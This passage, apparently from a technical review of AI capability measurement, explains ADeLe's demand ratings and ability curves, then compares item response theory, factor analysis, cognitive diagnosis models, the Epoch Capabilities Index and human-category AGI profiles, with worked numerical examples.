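| 2 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | Less than 0.03% |

Zhou and colleagues used this as a rule of thumb and left proper calibration to later work. The Sally–Anne test suggests calibration is needed. Most children pass it by about age five, so the rule would put it at level 0 or 1, not 4. If the scales depart from the rule by different amounts, a model that scores 4 in both logic and mind modelling may be much stronger in one than the other. Comparing two models on the same scale is safer than comparing one model's scores across scales.

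The levels are also meant to have meaningful ratios, so that a level 6 question demands twice as much as a level 3 question. Under the rule, people who can answer a level 6 question are about a thousand times rarer than those who can answer a level 3 question. Calling that "twice the demand" is a convention, and little in the results depends on it.

### Memorised, bundled and guessable questions

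A model that has seen test questions during training may have memorised the answers, a problem evaluators call *contamination*. The atypicality rubric is meant to capture this risk by rating how unusual a question is, on the assumption that a model is more likely to have seen something similar to a common question.

The atypicality rating is only indirect evidence of contamination. GPT-4o rates how unusual the question looks and has no access to the training data of the model under test. A strange question that leaked onto the internet will get a high rating even if the model has memorized the answer, and a newly written textbook exercise will get a low one. GPT-4o passes 98% of the questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to low atypicality and therefore high contamination, but the questions may also be easy for it.

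The *volume* rating accounts for questions that combine many small tasks. If a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get ten right only about 60% of the time, even though none is harder than the others. Without a rating for volume, the failures would look like a weakness in quantitative reasoning.

*Unguessability* ranges from 0, for a question that gives the answer away, to 100, for a good open-ended question. Test designers often make a multiple-choice question harder by adding options, which changes the score without changing the thinking required. Zhou and colleagues treat unguessability as a nineteenth dimension outside the profile because it describes the format of a question rather than an ability the model needs.

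### A language model as the rater

For each rating, GPT-4o received one rubric and one question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. It produced 289,944 ratings in total. The human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single rubric. At that rate, one person would have needed about 2,900 to 5,800 hours for the whole battery.

Five of the researchers rated 50 questions for each rubric, with three people rating every question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the others by majority vote. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones would. Agreement among the researchers averaged 0.83 before discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94.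 Under the usual formula for this index, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 levels. This accuracy is good enough for averages over hundreds of questions, but a rating of 3 on a single question could easily have been a 2 or a 4.

Having a language model rate tests that language models will take may seem circular. GPT-4o might give high ratings to questions that are hard for it. Since language models tend to fail the same questions, such ratings would predict failures without describing the abilities they are named after.

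Zhou and colleagues report several checks in their supplement. When they replaced GPT-4o as the rater with DeepSeek-V3, from a different company, the ratings agreed with the human ones almost as well (0.83) and predicted the models' results about equally well. GPT-4o's results were still the easiest to predict, so its predictability did not come from having rated the questions itself. Ratings from a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed less well with the human ones (0.74). When they shuffled the answer options of 200 questions, GPT-4o's new ratings were very close to the old ones. A single GPT-4o rating of how difficult each question seemed predicted results clearly worse than the separate rubrics did.

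The last check is the most useful evidence against circularity because it shows that the rubrics add information beyond GPT-4o's general estimate of difficulty. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence, since that model was trained on similar text and may make the same errors as GPT-4o. Only the comparison with people checks the ratings against something other than a language model, but it covered just 50 questions per scale, and the raters had helped develop the method.

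The larger errors also seem to be overestimates. When GPT-4o and the humans differed by two or more levels on a question's highest demand, GPT-4o always gave the higher rating. For example, it gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for applied science, where the humans had agreed on 0. These errors inflate the profile, because a model that answers an easy question gets credit for a hard one.

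### From answers to an ability level

To estimate a model's logical reasoning, the evaluator selects questions on which no other demand is rated higher than logic. At level 3, these questions are rated 3 for logic and no higher than 3 on the other 17 scales. The evaluator then calculates the model's success rate at each level and fits a falling logistic curve, which Zhou and colleagues call a *subject characteristic curve*, to the results. The model's logical reasoning ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

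Suppose a model answers 98%, 93%, 80%, 55% and 27% of the selected questions at levels 1 to 5. The curve that fits these results is

chance of success = σ(1.2 × (4.17 − level))

where σ is the same logistic function as in a measurement layout. The curve crosses 50% at 4.17, so the model's ability is about 4.2. The 1.2 describes how steeply success falls as the level rises. An ability of 4.2 does not mean that the model can do everything up to level 4. It fails a fifth of the questions at level 3 and nearly half of those at level 4.

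Adding copies of hard questions lowers a model's average but does not change its ability score. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, passes 62% of the 3,785 questions selected for natural science. Adding 500 copies of the 699 hardest would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3.

Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result of 0% at level 20 and give it half of the total weight in the fit, so that every curve eventually comes down. They also define ability as the area under the curve, because the level where the curve crosses 50% can be negative for a weak model. In the example, the area is 4.18, so the choice of definition makes no difference. But a model that starts at 30% at level 0 and declines with a steepness of 0.5 never reaches 50%, and the area under its curve still gives it an ability of 0.7.

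The curves also do not account for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that can answer a third without guessing will get half right, because it will guess a quarter of the rest correctly. With the steepness in the example, this makes the ability estimate about 0.6 levels too high. The error is about 0.2 levels with ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, which supplies a third of the battery.

### Why an uneven profile distorts the estimates

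A level 4 logic question stays in the selection as long as none of its other demands exceeds 4, so it may also require level 4 chemistry knowledge. A model that reasons well but knows little chemistry might pass 80% of the level 4 logic questions that need no chemistry and 20% of those that need a lot. If the battery contains equal numbers of both, the model passes 50% of them and its measured logic ability is 4. Without the questions that need a lot of chemistry, it would pass 80%, and its measured ability would be about 1.2 levels higher with the steepness used above.

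One serious weakness can therefore lower the estimates of a model's strengths and make its profile look flatter than it should. A measurement layout is less prone to this error because it estimates all the abilities together and can attribute the failures to chemistry.

The supplement acknowledges that the ability estimates depend on how demands are correlated in the battery. This qualifies the main article's claim that a model's ability levels are independent of the choice of questions. Adding copies of hard questions doesn't change the levels, but changing which demands occur together can. Ideally, each question would require only one ability, but such questions are very rare. Most pairs of demands in ADeLe have low or moderate correlations. The only two correlations above 0.8 are those of learning and abstraction with logical reasoning and with critical thinking.

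The selection also leaves some abilities with few questions. For the OpenAI and Meta models, the mind-modelling curve uses 343 of the 16,108 questions, of which only 13 are at level 5. Bins with fewer than 100 questions get less weight in the fit, which reduces the effect of a few odd results but doesn't make up for the missing data.

### Size, reasoning and distillation

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families. Developers made the DeepSeek models by *distillation*, which means training a small model on the output of a much larger one. The larger model here was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

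| Family | Share of the battery passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Babbage-002 10.2%, Davinci-002 15.7%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 41.4%, GPT-4o 71.3%, o1-mini 77.0%, o1 84.3% |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 1B 21.6%, 3B 37.8%, 11B 46.3%, 90B 64.5%, 405B 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | 1.5B 35.3%, 7B 55.5%, 14B 69.8%, 32B 74.8% |

(1B stands for a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.)

Knowledge depends mostly on model size, with larger models reaching higher levels on the knowledge scales than small and distilled ones. Reasoning models do better in logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also in identifying relevant information and in mind modelling. The distilled models share these gains, even the one with 7 billion parameters. The 14B distilled model and the 405B Llama pass almost the same share of the battery, although the Llama is about 29 times as large. Despite their similar totals,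 the two are probably not equally suited to factual questions or to logic puzzles.

The ordinary models could use at most 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while the reasoning models could use 16,384, so some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from the higher limit. The gain in mind modelling is also hard to compare across families, because the published curves for the DeepSeek models use 1,237 questions on that scale instead of 343.

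Zhou and colleagues find diminishing returns to size on nearly every scale, and pass rates show the same pattern. For each doubling in size, Llama's pass rate rose by about 6 percentage points between 11 and 90 billion parameters, but by less than 2 between 90 and 405 billion. However, the largest Llama model comes from a slightly different release than the others, and two model families with four or five sizes each are limited evidence for a general law.

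Because the scales stay fixed, researchers can also use them to track progress over time. OpenAI's June 2023 model passed 41% of the battery, its May 2024 model 71%, its September 2024 model 77% and its December 2024 model 84%. The first jump came with a newer general model and the later ones with reasoning models, which improved mainly on particular scales. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, reports that GPT-5 also improved on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want. All 15 models in the main study are now old, so their profiles are more useful for judging the method than for choosing a model.

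### What the benchmarks measure

The ratings can also describe a benchmark before any model is tested on it. If a benchmark is supposed to measure logic, its questions should cover a good range of logic levels and require little of anything else. Zhou and colleagues turned this into two criteria. A benchmark is *sensitive* to an ability if its questions have a mean level of at least 2 on that scale and a standard deviation of at least 1. It is *specific* if the mean is below 2 on every scale that it isn't supposed to measure.

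None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical knowledge and calculation, but it met the sensitivity criterion only on the scale for attention and scanning, which is finding the relevant details in a long text. The law-school admission test was sensitive to everyday knowledge and social science, but not to the analytical and logical reasoning it is meant to assess. Six benchmarks did not meet the sensitivity criterion on any scale.

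The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and the sensitivity test penalizes benchmarks designed for one level of difficulty. TruthQuest, a set of puzzles about who is lying, is among the six that failed it entirely, yet GPT-4o solved only 43% of the puzzles. A test with every question at level 4 can still show whether a model's ability is above or below that level, but it can't show that the ability is 2.

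The ratings are at their most useful in explaining contradictory results. The 14B distilled DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. Its scores on four benchmarks that people use to test "reasoning" could hardly be further apart:

| Benchmark | Score | Typical demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.5% | Quantitative 2, logical 1, abstraction 0 |
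| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Reasoning mostly 3, some 4 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 59.1% | Reasoning around 3, with high demands on scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning mostly 4, a few 5 |

The same model could appear to reason well to someone who looked only at the first row, or not at all to someone who looked only at the last, because the tests make different demands. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but is harder for the model because it requires more knowledge of natural and applied science.

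The profile explains the order of the scores better than their size. With an ability of 4.3 in logic, the model should pass more than half of the level 4 questions that have no demand above that level, but it passes only 13% of OlymMATH Hard. Part of the gap may come from a few questions at level 5 and from high demands on mathematical knowledge. Level 4 probably also covers a wide range of difficulty, with olympiad problems at the top.

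In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues apply the same analysis to a 2025 dispute. Shojaee and colleagues had given reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models' success collapsed as the number of discs grew, and many people took this as proof that the models cannot reason. According to the ratings, extra discs mainly add volume, while the demand for reasoning stays at about 2 to 4.

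That reading is reasonable, since the rule for moving the discs never changes. But a tower of ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves, and keeping such a long plan in order may well be a separate ability. The rubrics define this as volume, so their ratings can't show whether it should count as reasoning.

### Predicting single answers

To test whether the ratings predict results, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. Each forest used a question's 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. The researchers compared the forests with two programs that use the question's text instead. One uses the average meaning of the words, and the other is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained for this task.

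They scored the predictions in two ways. *Discrimination* is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model passed than to one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. *Calibration error* is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a model passes 75% of the questions to which the program gave an 80% chance, the error for those questions is 0.05.

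On new questions from familiar tasks, the ratings scored 0.84 for discrimination, about the same as the trained language model. Their calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the language model and 0.03 for the program based on word meanings. The random forest took four seconds to train on a laptop, while the trained language model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, although a language model first had to produce the ratings.

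The more important test used tasks or entire benchmarks that the programs had not seen in training. With new tasks, discrimination was 0.81 for the ratings, 0.79 for the trained language model and 0.74 for word meanings. With new benchmarks, discrimination for the ratings fell to 0.75 and their calibration error rose to 0.04, but the other two worsened considerably more. This test was stricter than the tests of measurement layouts in earlier sections, which mostly held back random items. The results support the idea that demands carry over to new material better than the wording of questions does.

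The supplement repeats the test with fewer ratings. The table shows average discrimination, in which stronger models count for more.

| Information used | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
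| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Predictions from six ratings are nearly as accurate as predictions from 19, so their accuracy is not evidence that the battery measures 18 separate abilities. The advantage over a single difficulty rating also falls from 0.11 on new questions to 0.05 on new benchmarks, where the extra detail was supposed to help most.

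The three extra dimensions predict a good deal on their own, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that memorisation, bundling and guessing drive many benchmark results. They may be right, but atypicality and volume also correlate with the other demands, so both may partly reflect ordinary difficulty.

None of these predictions uses the ability profile, because the random forest learns directly from the ratings and the model's past answers. The supplement also tests a formula that uses the profile. It applies the logistic function to the difference between ability and demand on each of the 18 scales, adds a term for guessability, and takes a kind of average. The best version reached 0.76 for discrimination, with a calibration error of 0.11. So the profile is informative, but relying on it alone loses much of the accuracy. On an open-ended question the guessability term is zero, which limits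 the best version's predictions to 81% even for a model with unlimited ability. This flaw would be easy to fix.

Microsoft says that comparing a model's profile with a task's demands predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy". The closest figure in the *Nature* article is a discrimination score of 0.882 for GPT-4o, which is not the share of correct predictions. That score comes from the random forest rather than the profile, and it applies to new questions from familiar tasks rather than to new tasks. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, perhaps partly because the researchers had removed the questions on which the graders disagreed about its answers.

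### The ceiling at level 5 and the limits of text

The top level, 5+, covers questions from those that one person in 10,000 can answer to those that nobody has ever answered. Zhou and colleagues say the battery has very few good questions at this level. OpenAI's o1 already scored above 5 on some ability scales, so those scores come from extending the curve past the hardest questions.

Such estimates are sensitive to small errors. If a model passes 97% of the questions at level 4 and 92% at level 5, a logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at level 7.4. If it passes 94% at level 5 instead, the curve crosses at 8.8. A handful of wrongly graded answers could account for those two percentage points and so change the estimated ability by 1.4 levels. For models much stronger than o1, the battery can show that an ability is high but not how high, and a chart of progress over time would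 mostly reflect the shape of the fitted curve. Zhou and colleagues plan to add higher levels and leave the existing ones unchanged, so that old and new profiles remain comparable.

The battery is also limited to text questions with short answers that a grader can check. It does not involve robots and only partly covers navigation. The Sally–Anne test includes questions about where a marble is, but every move is described in words, so a model can pass without tracking anything it has seen. The battery does not test object permanence in the sense used in the Animal-AI experiments.

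The supplement mentions a second version that would add easy questions on spatial reasoning, where the current curves fit badly. In May 2026, the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, still presented the first version. The rubrics are public and other researchers can extend them, as Prunty and colleagues did for their battery of workplace abilities.

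## Choosing between profiling one agent and comparing many

Measurement layouts and ADeLe both need a description of what each item demands, but *population methods* don't. They estimate abilities from the pattern of passes and failures across a whole table, with a row for each system and a column for each item. If only the strongest systems pass an item, it counts as hard, even if nobody knows what makes it hard.

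Comparing agents works best with a great many systems. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a table of 4,416 language models and 21,176 questions, whereas the Animal-AI competition had 68 entrants.

### Item response theory

The most common population method, item response theory, uses the same S-shaped curve as a measurement layout. Its two-parameter version is

chance of passing = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

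Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's slope, or *discrimination*. A system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time when the slope is 1 and 95% when the slope is 3, so steep items separate systems of similar ability well. For multiple-choice items, evaluators often add a third parameter for guessing, which sets a minimum chance of passing.

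The software estimates all these numbers together from the table. As in Prunty and colleagues' model, the data do not determine the overall level of the abilities or the size of a unit, so the evaluator has to set the scale by convention, for example by giving the abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Under that convention, a system's ability estimate can change when researchers add other systems to the study. Suppose a study includes only systems A and B, with estimates of −1 and 1. Researchers then add C and D, which would have been at 3 and 5 on the old scale.

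| | A and B only | After adding C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of A | −1 | −1.34 |
| Ability of B | 1 | −0.45 |
| Ability of C | – | 0.45 |
| Ability of D | – | 1.34 |
| Difficulty of one item | 0 | −0.89 |
| Slope of that item | 1 | 2.24 |
| B's chance of passing it | 73% | 73% |

B is exactly as good as before, but its ability score has fallen from 1 to −0.45. Permanently fixing the scores of two familiar systems prevents this kind of shift.

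Adding items can change how systems rank in a way that rescaling cannot undo. Suppose system X scores 80% on a mathematics test and 50% on a coding test of the same length, while Y scores 40% and 70%. In the simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, all items have the same slope and a system's rank depends only on its total score. X therefore ranks first, averaging 65% to Y's 55%. If researchers add two more coding tests of the same length with the same results, Y overtakes X by 62.5% to 57.5%. The "ability" that the scale measures is now closer to coding ability.

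Companies that build their own versions of a public scale can have trouble comparing their scores with the public ones. For example, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic adapted such a scale for internal use and added its own benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the public and private data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

The method's great advantage is that it needs fewer test items. Once evaluators know how difficult each item is, they can choose the next one based on the system's results so far, as adaptive school and university tests do. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 172 language models on 22 benchmarks, in which this procedure estimated benchmark scores to within 2% using 1% to 18% of the items. On a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, about 31 were enough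 for a reliable estimate.

Item response theory can also help find faulty items, such as those that strong systems fail and weak ones pass. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, are faulty. In one case, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". They say that removing the faulty questions raised DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second place among 11 models, and its score from 80.9% to 94.6%. Removal alone can't explain the rise in score, because even if the model had failed every faulty question, its score would have risen only to 88.7%. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the grading.

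### How many abilities do language models have?

Evaluators must set the number of abilities in an item response model in advance, and they often assume there is only one. *Factor analysis* helps researchers estimate the number. It treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error specific to that benchmark. If systems that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, both benchmarks get a large weight, or *loading*, on the same factor. Researchers then name the factor after whatever those benchmarks seem to have in common.

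The method comes from research on human intelligence. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies it to language models and describes the analogy between models and human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind on language models. The researchers analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, core language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at core language modelling, a trade-off that an average score would hide. But 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

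Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more models, but many of the 3,862 on the public leaderboard they used were near-copies of one another. They cut the list to 591, partly by comparing names, and got similar results with two looser selections. They found a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller one that combined knowledge with reading and writing, rather than the four groups they had expected from a theory of human intelligence. The general factor explained about 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

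Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79% for the leading models of August 2026. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but that analysis covers only 19 models and five benchmarks, so a second factor would be hard to detect.

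An agent's abilities can differ widely even when one factor dominates. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between 17 benchmarks is 0.73. If this were an ordinary correlation, scores on one benchmark would account for only about 53% of the variation in scores on another.

The choice of systems can also create a dominant factor. Here are four invented models:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
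|---|---|---|
| Small model A | 20% | 30% |
| Small model B | 30% | 20% |
| Large model C | 80% | 90% |
| Large model D | 90% | 80% |

Across all four models, scores on the two tests correlate at 0.95, so the tests appear to measure the same ability. But among models of the same size, the one that does better on the first test does worse on the second. The general factor would not help someone choose between C and D.

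Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that something like this happens in real data. He found a factor that explained 72% of the shared variation among 19 tasks and was closely related to model size. When he added size to the analysis and replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, the largest factor's share fell to 41%. The curves without size also gave 41%, so they seem to account for the drop. Adjusting for size did lower the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of their overlap.

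Kearns also questions whether language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. The mix of models also changes quickly, so a factor found in one year's models may not exist in the next year's.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for a general factor. There may be one underlying ability that helps with everything, or there may be many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. In Epoch's data, the main dimension captured about half of the variation, and a weak second dimension separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models were relatively good at long tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This slightly favours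 the explanation based on many unrelated abilities, although the second dimension was only borderline statistically significant.

Factor analysis works only from differences between systems, so an ability that all of them have, or all of them lack, will not appear as a factor. If every entrant in a competition lacked object permanence, the analysis could not reveal the lack.

### Skills that are present or absent

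*Cognitive diagnosis models* treat each skill as something a system either has or lacks. The evaluator draws up a table of which item needs which skills. For an agent in a simulated arena, it might look like this:

| Item | Navigation | Ramps | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reward on flat ground | Yes | No | No |
| Visible reward up a ramp | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden reward on flat ground | Yes | No | Yes |
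| Hidden reward up a ramp | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent passes an item if it has every skill the item needs, unless it slips. If it lacks any of those skills, it fails unless it guesses correctly. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%, an agent that can navigate and use ramps but lacks object permanence should pass 90% of the items of the first two types and 20% of the other two. The earlier worked example, with four possible agents and two kinds of item, was a small model of this type.

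Three skills make eight possible profiles, but these items can distinguish only five. An agent that cannot navigate has the same low chance of passing every item, so its results can't show whether it has the other two skills. The evaluator can see this from the table before testing any agents.

The rule for combining skills matters as much as the table that lists each item's skills. Under an "and" rule, an agent needs all the skills listed for an item, while under an "or" rule it needs only one. An agent that reliably passes an item listed under planning and memory therefore gets credit for both skills under the "and" rule, but for at least one of them under the "or" rule.

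These models fall between the two approaches, because experts write the skill table while the slip and guess rates usually come from the results of many test-takers. They are easy to read and suit a checklist of skills, but they are a poor fit for abilities that come in degrees. For example, they cannot represent an agent that remembers a reward for three seconds but not for ten.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

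Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines language models' results on many benchmarks into one number. The index applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items, so each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks those two took.

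Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. In its example of how slopes differ, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but a model needs roughly 35 more points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

The units partly depend on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them with IQ points and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. This is a problem for using the shape of the curve to judge whether progress is speeding up, but much less of a problem for ranking models.

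Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. In their data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

### Why one axis could not hold both people and models

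The problem got worse when researchers outside Epoch added human test-takers to the scale. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of expert science questions. Many language models show the opposite pattern.

The same people score above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. A single ability scale with positive slopes cannot represent both results, because a test-taker with higher ability then has a higher expected score on *every* benchmark. The one-axis version avoided this problem by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

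In September 2026, the researchers published a version with four abilities. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. They named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
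| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ | Unknown, because no recent model took these tests |

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did, but it needed strong assumptions because only 6% of the table had any data. Without them, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and favoured results in which each new release in a model family was better than the last. The second assumption is plausible, but some of the progress in the results comes from it rather than from the data.

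Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different solution, in which the leading models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence. The two solutions fit the scores equally well. More human results would help to choose between them, and so would running the old benchmarks on current models.

### Profiles made from human categories

Another approach takes its categories from research on people and reports a score for each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It awards up to 10 points in each of ten domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis.

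| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The breakdown is more informative than the total. For example, GPT-5 scored 57 overall despite getting no points for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets a very high score in one domain hide the absence of another ability. A geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) would avoid this, but it would give both models zero and hide all the progress between them.

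These are category subtotals, so a 4 in working memory isn't necessarily as good as a 4 in vision. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than supply a fixed test, and anyone may assess performance on them by hand, so two evaluators could reach different totals.

It is also doubtful whether human categories describe how abilities divide up in a machine. Ilić and Gignac started from the same theory and could not separate knowledge from reading and writing in language models. This matters a good deal to anyone who wants to explain a failure by a low domain score, but less if the ten domains are only a checklist of what an educated adult can do, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

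Google DeepMind's March 2026 paper, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, proposes a similar framework. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, two of which combine others. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty and compare its profile with results from a representative sample of people. The scores would then show how the system compares with people, such as "better than 70% of adults", which points out of 10 do not show. Many of the tests did not yet exist, and DeepMind launched a public contest to build them.

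### The same answers under different theories

In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that every evaluation assumes some theory of capability, and that evaluators should state which one. Reporting an average treats every item as equally informative. Item response theory assumes an underlying ability that counts for more on some items than on others, and a cognitive diagnosis model assumes a particular list of skills.

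To show that the choice matters, researchers analysed the results of seven language models on eight tasks in four ways. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model was equally accurate on two tasks, and its estimated ability was higher on the task with harder questions.

The diagnosis of skills changed more. Jo and Wilson's first skill table linked recommending films to social reasoning. The models did badly at this task, so they got low estimates for social reasoning. When a second version of the table added "world knowledge" as a possible cause of the same failures, those estimates rose markedly, although the models' answers had not changed.

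The experiment doesn't show which diagnosis is right. An evaluator could test this by giving the models the facts they need about each film. If the models still failed, a lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation.

Jo and Wilson also point out that all these theories come from testing people and treat errors as random. A language model's errors often depend on the question's wording. They therefore averaged over several phrasings of each question, which assumes that the effects of wording cancel out.

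Jo and Wilson discuss two objections. The first is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and a developer comparing this week's version with last week's needs a quick number, not a theory. That seems right for this purpose, but people later reuse the same numbers in public claims about reasoning or progress. The second is that an evaluation should predict what happens in use, whatever it measures. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction is the final test, but they think a stated theory makes it clearer what an evaluation predicts. They recommend a short "evaluation card" that states what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve and which sources of variation the evaluator ignored. The card should also report whether another plausible theory would change the conclusion.

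### What each approach depends on

Population methods work better when there are plenty of systems and nobody knows what makes the items hard. They need no hand-written demands, and they can detect a source of difficulty that experts would have missed. But their results depend on which systems and items are in the data. If a new kind of agent fails for reasons that never affected the other systems, item difficulties estimated from those systems will be misleading.

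Results from single-agent methods keep their meaning as systems change. An agent with a range of 20 units has that range whether its competitors are better or worse. But this stability depends on how well experts choose the demands.

The two approaches can check each other. For example, the object permanence battery rates one second of hiding among eight places as equally demanding as four seconds among two. With results from enough varied agents, researchers could test this assumption by estimating the difficulty of both kinds of item from the results alone. If the difficulties differed, the rating would need to change, at least for agents like those tested.

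Researchers can also combine the two approaches by learning to predict an item's difficulty from its features, so they don't have to try out each new item first. Truong and colleagues cite a study of school reading tests in which predicted and measured difficulty correlated at 0.77. They say nobody has yet tested the idea on more complex work, such as multi-step problems or interactive tasks.

| Method | Data it needs | What people must supply | Best use | Main risk |
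|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement layout | One agent's results on many varied items | Demands and formulas | Explaining one agent's failures | A missing demand |
| ADeLe | One model's answers to rated questions | Rubrics for the ratings | Comparing language models over time | Ratings that reflect human difficulty |
| Item response theory | Item results from many systems | The number of abilities | Ranking systems, shortening tests, finding faulty items | A scale that changes with the systems and items |
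| Factor analysis | Scores of many systems on many tests | Names for the factors | Finding tests that overlap | Mistaking the effect of size for an ability |
| Cognitive diagnosis model | Item results, preferably from many systems | A table of items and skills | Checking which skills are missing | A wrong table, or skills that come in degrees |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Benchmark averages for many models | Two reference models | Tracking general progress | Hiding specialised strengths |
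| Average by human category | Test results in every category | Categories and their weights | Checking for gaps against human abilities | Categories that do not fit machines |

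## Using a profile to find out why an agent fails

A developer whose agent keeps failing wants to know what to change. A profile can suggest an answer, but the answer remains a guess until somebody makes the change and tests the agent again. The full procedure has five steps:

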